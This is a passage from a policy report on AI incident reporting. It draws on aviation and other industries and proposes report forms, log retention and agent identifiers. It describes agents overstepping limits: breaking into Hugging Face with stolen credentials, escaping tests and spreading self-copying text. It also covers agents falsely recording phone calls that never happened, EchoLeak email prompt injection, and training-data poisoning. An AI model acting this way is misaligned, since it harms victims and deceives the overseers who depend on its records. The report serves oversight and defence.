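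Immunity matters because the person who made a mistake is often the only one who knows about it. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Without this protection, pilots would risk their careers by reporting mistakes, and most near misses would stay secret. Doctors have similar fears. In one survey cited in the same comparison, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

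The promise is more credible because NASA, which collects the reports, is separate from the regulator and cannot punish anyone. The separation also helps when the regulator is part of the problem, since an agency has a reason not to look too closely at reports of its own mistakes. After the TWA crash, investigators criticised the FAA for failing to clear up confusion over air traffic instructions, even though it had known about the confusion for years.

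NASA's analysts combine reports about the same aviation event before they remove names and other identifying details, so they can connect a pilot's account with a controller's without revealing who either person is. A body that received AI reports with the names already removed could not match them this way. NASA's public database, however, cannot show how often a problem happens, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more willing to report than others.

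This system has been hard to copy. The US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did not work. Immunity and an independent host were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join.

AI developers might be no more willing to report. A useful report would contain details they compete on, and their staff rarely have unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Immunity protects the career of a pilot who reports an honest mistake, but an AI company could use it to escape responsibility for a test it had been warned to stop. One answer would be to protect the engineer who reports the event but not the company, as long as the report could not be used as evidence against the engineer's colleagues.

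### Independent investigation of crashes

Confidential reports are of little use after a fatal crash, when many people already know what happened and some have a reason to hide the cause. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation governs crash investigations. The country where the crash happened normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. The investigators must be independent, and their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. They should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

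In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but has no power to regulate. Airlines and manufacturers can take part in its investigations, contributing their expertise and getting early access to the findings. Courts hearing claims for damages cannot use the board's reports as evidence, so companies risk less by being candid.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how quickly comparable records can reveal a common cause. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew regained control after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The captain's note to maintenance staff left out important symptoms. The same aircraft crashed the next day with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators described the earlier flight in a preliminary report within 30 days. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing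 157 people. Officials compared its flight path with that of the Lion Air crash, and within three days regulators had grounded the model almost everywhere.

The same crashes also show the system's main weakness, which is that investigators can only make recommendations. A precise early report failed to prevent the second crash because the FAA judged the risk acceptable and let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots.

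Rules like aviation's Annex 13 would have changed the investigation of the Hugging Face attack more than any reporting deadline would have. OpenAI chose to let outside investigators in and agreed with them on what they would examine, whereas an airline can decide neither. Investigators could also have insisted on copies of the message board before agents could alter it.

Unlike air crash investigators, people investigating an AI failure can rerun the event with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But they lack the equivalent of a flight recorder. Aviation rules specify what an aircraft must record and what crash conditions the recorder must survive, whereas each AI company decides what its agents log and how long to keep the logs.

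### Lessons from nine other industries

Finance, food safety and aviation have well-known reporting systems, so lessons drawn from them may reflect unusual successes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* is a useful check because it covers nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Only aviation directly overlaps with the three examples above. The comparison does not weigh costs against benefits.

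Experience in other industries strongly supports collecting near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system limited to serious harm would have missed nearly all of them. Experience also supports keeping confidential reporting for learning separate from enforcement. Few systems try to combine the two, because the threat of punishment discourages the frank reports that learning requires. An AI regulator would probably need two reporting channels, one compulsory and one confidential.

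Pesticide reporting seems a better model for AI than aviation reporting. Aviation is a single industry with trained staff, while pesticides can harm farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crops. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres, laboratories and state governments all report to many different agencies. AI failures can also appear far from the developer, and the people who notice them may not know which model was involved. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. If AI users do the same, many reports of failures would go first to the company that sold the service, which would have to pass them on.

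Even aviation needs more than one reporting channel, and the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff. A study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%. For AI, separate channels could let a developer, a testing contractor and a customer each describe the same failure from their own records.

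Clear definitions matter as much as the number of reporting channels. Some US states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies could exploit an AI reporting rule in the same way if it exempted unreleased models or tests designed to elicit bad behaviour.

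Adding rules can make reporting harder if they are not coordinated. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicated others. Reporting is simpler for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, because people report to one centre, run by the US Coast Guard, which alerts the right agencies. Frontier AI developers have no such centre, even when they must report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office.

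## Proposals for reports that would show spread

Companies already publish accounts of what their agents did wrong, often when no law requires it. The start-up Manifold Security keeps a ledger of these disclosures. By 30 October 2026, it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause.

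Manifold sells software that monitors agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manifold raises $8M to secure autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints* (2026), so it benefits if companies' own disclosures look inadequate. IT Brew does not explain how Manifold chose the incidents or what it counted as a full explanation.

The 70-day figure also depends on which event counts as the start of an incident. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack 10 days after the 11 July break-in, but 70 days after an agent left the first note in the package store. Manifold counts from the first action, so its figure combines the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it then took to disclose it. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January breach and disclosed it the following month.

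The true median is probably longer than 70 days because the ledger is still missing slower disclosures. For example, an incident from September could be in the ledger by 30 October only if the company disclosed it within two months. The ledger will also never include incidents that companies don't disclose.

For tracing spread, the delay matters less than the lack of model versions, which are known for only about 7 of the 59 incidents (12%). The 59 incidents form 1,711 pairs that could be checked for a shared model version, but both versions are known in only 21 of them.

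### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both draw on news articles. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that neither contains logs of what an agent did, details of the system or information about its tools. The AI Incident Database classifies incidents by categories such as industry and type of harm, which helps readers follow general trends. But without logs or system details, readers usually cannot tell which other agents the failed agent was in contact with, or what its model was trained on.

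The AI Incident Database can group incidents with the same cause, but somebody has to discover the cause first. Gomez and colleagues used four of its entries on disinformation campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors had connected the four without using data from the AI systems. One entry concerned the Pravda network, more than 280 websites that planted disinformation for AI developers to collect as training data. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. This looks like a common-cause failure across competing companies, and a report on any one chatbot would probably not have revealed it.

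In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework so that different countries could collect comparable reports. A common format makes reports easier to match, but people can report only what they know. A hospital can name the product that failed but may not know which model it uses, and is even less likely to know which other models that model learned from.

### Evidence worth keeping

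Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report include the exact model and system version, the tools the agent used and their versions, and any parts of the logs that are not sensitive. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would keep the remaining evidence, including complete logs, the model's written reasoning and a record of what changed in each new version, for investigators who ask for it.

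One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, even if the recipient clicked nothing. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices described the attack but did not explain why the model followed the email's instructions, so outsiders could not judge whether the fix would stop similar messages.

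Records of changes matter because even a developer may not know which change caused a failure. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem. A company whose agent began to misbehave that week would have had to know about the update to suspect it as the cause.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with 23 experts about attacks on agents. It proposes adding to reports what an agent read from its memory and wrote to it, which tasks it delegated, and which messages it exchanged with other agents. In the earlier example of three companies, these records would show when company B's agent saved the infected text and when it passed the text on. The paper also warns that computers' clocks may disagree, which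 could make an agent appear to have passed on a text before receiving it.

Companies may delete this evidence before anyone asks for it. EU law requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the law does not specifically require records of memory or delegation, and that an attacker who corrupts an agent gradually may go undetected for more than six months. Many logs are deleted much sooner. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and it let some approved customers opt to have nothing stored. If companies typically take 70 days to disclose an incident, a business that first hears of it from the news will often have deleted the relevant messages.

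Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and would put private data at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest a short default retention period, with longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases, and for logs that an investigation needs. A company could also delete the content of ordinary messages but keep a list of which agents exchanged them and when, so that investigators would still know whom to ask.

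*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends that the suppliers of agents' tools keep logs too. An agent's operator can see how a tool affected the agent. The supplier can see what agents did with the tool, so it might notice that agents from ten unrelated companies had started making the same strange request.

### Identifiers for agents

Combining logs is difficult if the same agent appears under a different name in each. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent an identifier that it carries from one service to another. The identifier would belong to one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools, because two copies of the same model can behave differently. Cryptography would make the identifier hard to forge. If an agent created other agents to do parts of its work, their identifiers could link back to it.

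Existing substitutes for a permanent identifier do not work well, because an access token identifies an agent only at the service that accepts it, and an internet address can change or be shared by several users. With a permanent identifier, an investigator could find company B's agent in both the platform's records and company C's.

An identifier could also link an agent to the person or company responsible for it without making their name public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when necessary. This would have helped on Moltbook, where a thousand agents run by one person could look like a thousand independent cases.

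Identifiers are of little use until most services recognise them, and security improvements that require everyone's cooperation spread slowly. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it offline worldwide, because other networks had no way to verify the routing information it sent out. Networks have been slow to adopt routing information that can be verified. Attackers could also steal identifiers, or use them to find valuable targets. And an agent that has escaped its limits may not use its own identifier. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to break into Hugging Face.

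### Reports from agents

Chan and colleagues also suggest letting agents file incident reports themselves. The company that runs agent A cannot see what A's message did to agent B, and no company can monitor an agent that someone runs entirely on a home computer. In both cases, the other agents involved might be the only ones able to report what happened.

The evidence on whether agents would report one another is mixed. In the experiments on self-copying text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the agent that had sent the text. But none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a person. An agent that has joined in can't be relied on to report the others, and agents that share a model may all join in.

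Agents can also write convincing false reports in enormous numbers, which an attacker could use to distract officials from a real incident. Verifying the person or company behind each report would make this harder. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues were also concerned about attacks on the reporting system itself. A report on self-copying text has to quote it, and an attacker could plausibly use the quoted text to infect an AI system that sorts the reports.

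### Warnings to everyone who uses a model

Software companies have a routine for handling flaws that affect many customers. Whoever discovers a flaw tells the maker privately. The maker prepares a fix, customers install it, and a public notice gives the flaw a standard number that everyone can refer to. An executive at the software company Ivanti told IT Brew that this routine would be a good starting point for disclosures about agents.

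*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA directly warned more than 7,600 organisations about flaws in their systems. The paper credits the programme with the removal of more than three million vulnerabilities.

An AI developer could send a similar notice to everyone who uses an affected model. The developer knows its direct customers, but they may have built products for thousands of others, and each customer would have to pass the warning on. If people can download the model, the developer may have no list of users. It is also unlikely to know which other developers trained models on the affected model's outputs, so a warning about an inherited trait might never reach those developers.

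Determining which systems a flaw affects is harder for AI models than for ordinary software, where two copies of the same program have the same bug. A malicious message may work on several unrelated models, or on one version of a model and not the next. Pustozerova and colleagues list this problem as an open research question. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that companies' tests concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect models' interactions with people and other systems. Such tests would produce few warnings about failures that require two agents.

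Developers can also warn one another. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Engineers may share details in confidence that no company would publish. But outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement works, and it does not cover testing contractors, non-member developers or customers. All four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests belong to the forum, yet the known warnings came through Irregular.

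### Finding a pattern in many reports

A warning system needs someone to notice the problem first. Gailmard and colleagues propose adverse-event reporting, which drug regulators use to find side effects after a medicine goes on sale. AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and developers, customers and the public could voluntarily report others.

A count of reports means little without knowing how widely people use the product. Researchers who study drug reports often work around this by comparing proportions. Suppose an AI regulator receives 10,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern one version of a model. Of those 1,000 reports, 40 (4%) involve agents that paid money to the wrong account, compared with 90 (1%) of the other 9,000. Wrong payments are therefore four times as common among reports about that version, which is a good reason to investigate it.

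The comparison requires reports to name the version. If only 12% did, as in Manifold's ledger, about 5 of the 40 reports and 11 of the 90 would be usable, and the difference could easily be chance. Even if every report were complete, news about one bad payment could prompt customers of the same model to report others. The comparison also could not show whether the cause was a faulty update or a malicious message to which the version was unusually susceptible.

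Gomez and colleagues' test for international escalation groups incidents by root cause, and parts of it do not require harm. For example, a developer's loss of control over its model leads to immediate escalation. The takeover of OpenAI's package store would arguably have qualified for this when staff discovered it, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The test also covers near misses. Security researchers got into an exposed Moltbook database in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was limited, but a thief could have used the tokens to take over huge numbers of agents at once, so the case qualified for an alert to other countries. Of the paper's ten cases, five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. Ten cases are too few to show how many alerts the test would produce in practice, and other assessors might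 have classified some differently.

### One form, filled in by two firms

Suppose an insurer and a furniture maker both use AI agents to pay invoices. Before changing a supplier's bank details, each agent is supposed to arrange a phone call to the supplier. In March both agents accept a thief's request without a call and record that the call took place. The firms have no dealings with each other, but both send a short form to the same authority.

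| Field | Insurer | Furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| First known failure | 3 March | 5 March |
| Date noticed | 20 March | 2 April |
| Form of the failure | False record of a phone call | False record of a phone call |
| Model version | Model P, version 4.1, since January | Model Q, version 2.0, since February |
| Model lineage | No outside teacher, according to P's developer | Trained partly on another model's answers; teacher not named |
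| Contacts | 41 outside agents, none identified | 12 outside agents, 9 identified |
| Shared suppliers | Payment tool from company T, version 7.3, installed 2 March | Payment tool from company T, version 7.3, installed 4 March |
| Retained logs | Complete, for six months | Complete, for 30 days; deletion stopped on 2 April |

The supplier field links the reports. The firms use different models, but both installed the same version of the payment tool, and each agent's first known failure came the next day. If the tool had nothing to do with the failures and each was equally likely to start on any day in March, the chance that both would start the day after installation is about 1 in 960. That is enough reason to call company T but not to blame it, because an official who compares enough fields in enough reports will eventually find a striking coincidence.

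A single outside agent might have sent both firms a message telling their agents to skip the call. No one can rule this out from the forms, because the insurer identified none of its 41 contacts. Model Q's unnamed teacher might be model P, in which case Q could have inherited a tendency to falsify records, which the new tool merely triggered. Nobody yet knows how many other customers installed version 7.3 without trouble.

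The authority could ask both firms to rerun their agents with the previous version of the tool. If the false records disappear, the tool is part of the cause. If a third model makes the calls correctly with version 7.3, the two models are probably also part of the cause. Investigators could test for a malicious message by rerunning the agents without the messages they received before the first failure.

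The last field shows which evidence is most urgent to preserve. The furniture maker stopped deleting its logs on 2 April, which saved those from 3 March onwards. Its first known failure was on 5 March. If it had noticed the problem three days later, it would have lost the record of that failure.

Neither firm could easily complete the lineage field alone. Ezell and colleagues note that developers can add information to reports that others file about their agents, so each firm could name its model and the developer could fill in the rest. The form would also need standard codes for suppliers, like the ones European financial companies use.

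### How much to require, and how soon

The main disagreement is whether to make such a form compulsory. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers are usually the only ones who can see a dangerous event early, but have the least incentive to report it. Developers also often cannot see the harm that follows, while the people who can see it do not know what caused it. These problems favour mandatory reporting. Gailmard and colleagues add that voluntary systems tend to receive too few reports, even when the law protects those who file them.

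Critics of broad reporting duties worry about getting too many useless reports. Gailmard and colleagues share this worry, so they keep their mandatory category narrow. They point out that the US drug regulator's Sentinel system also started with a few kinds of event and expanded later. Resources are also a constraint, since the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024.

A reporting threshold based only on severity would miss the harmless early stages of spread. A better rule would require a short report when a failure has apparently crossed between organisations, or probably came from a component that others use, even if the damage was small. If the reports used coded fields, computers could compare them, and officials would need to read only the reports that matched. Many reports would still match by chance because they involved the same popular model. The authority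 collecting them would therefore need to check whether a given failure makes up a larger share of that model's reports than of other models' reports, as drug-safety researchers do with side effects.

The timing of reports is easier to settle. A technology executive told IT Brew that a 70-day delay "might as well be two years", but acknowledged that companies need time to get their facts right and repair the flaw. The short form avoids much of this conflict because it does not require a cause. The insurer could have supplied its model version, suppliers and log policy on the day it noticed the problem. A company can explain the cause in a second report, once it has had time to test the explanation. An early explanation can mislead, as Anthropic's did when it first attributed its models' breaches mainly to an operational failure.

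A compulsory form would take staff time, especially at small companies that have never listed their agents' suppliers. But companies would need much of that list anyway to respond to a faulty update. Using existing reporting channels would save money. Gailmard and colleagues, for example, would send reports of AI failures in medical devices to the drug regulator and those in aviation to the aviation reporting system. Two failures in the same cascade could then be reported to different agencies, so the agencies would have to cross-reference their reports.

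### Lawsuits, secrets and private data

Companies also fear that a frank report will become evidence against them. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from even documenting an incident. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and were not wilfully negligent. Protection that is too broad could leave victims without a remedy. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but leave the original logs available to people who sue, so that a company neither gains nor loses much by reporting.

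Model lineage is probably the most sensitive field, because it can reveal how a developer trained its model. A developer could give the authority a permanent code for each teacher model instead of a name. Officials could then see that two failed models had the same teacher without publishing which one. This would reassure developers with ordinary trade secrets, but not those that trained on a competitor's model without permission, so lineage is likely to remain the least reliable part of any report.

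Logs may contain customers' names, letters and bank details, and European privacy law applies to incident reports. Companies could send edited extracts and keep the full logs for investigators. They would have to edit carefully, because removing the whole message that an agent received might also remove the unusual phrase that would have linked the report to another company's.

Making reports public would let outsiders check the authority's work. All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public access to at least summaries, and outside researchers have used the US drug regulator's data to find possible side effects. Ezell and colleagues worry that if only regulators can see the details, nobody will know whether the regulators analysed them well. But immediate publication would have revealed to thieves which payment tool to look for. The authority could warn company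 T's customers first and publish after T had repaired the tool. It could remove the reporting firms' names but keep the model versions, the supplier and the dates.

### Investigations by outsiders

A good form can help investigators decide where to look, but someone still has to examine the logs and rerun the agents, and the companies involved may not want to know the answer. METR has proposed standard questions for independent inquiries into the causes of AI incidents, and the Hugging Face investigators used similar ones. A fixed list makes it harder for a company to steer investigators away from an awkward subject, though the agreement with OpenAI still put some subjects off limits.

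Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers prepare secure access for investigators in advance, at the developer's offices or through a special connection. Investigators may need the same version of the model and surrounding software to reproduce the incident. Developers would therefore have to keep the old version when they replace a model.

Such inquiries are too expensive for most incidents. In the Hugging Face inquiry, one company held most of the evidence, but an inquiry into the two false phone calls would need records from two firms, two model developers and company T. It would make sense to reserve these inquiries for cases where short reports reveal a link the companies cannot explain, and to let the investigators, rather than the companies, make the final decision on what to examine.
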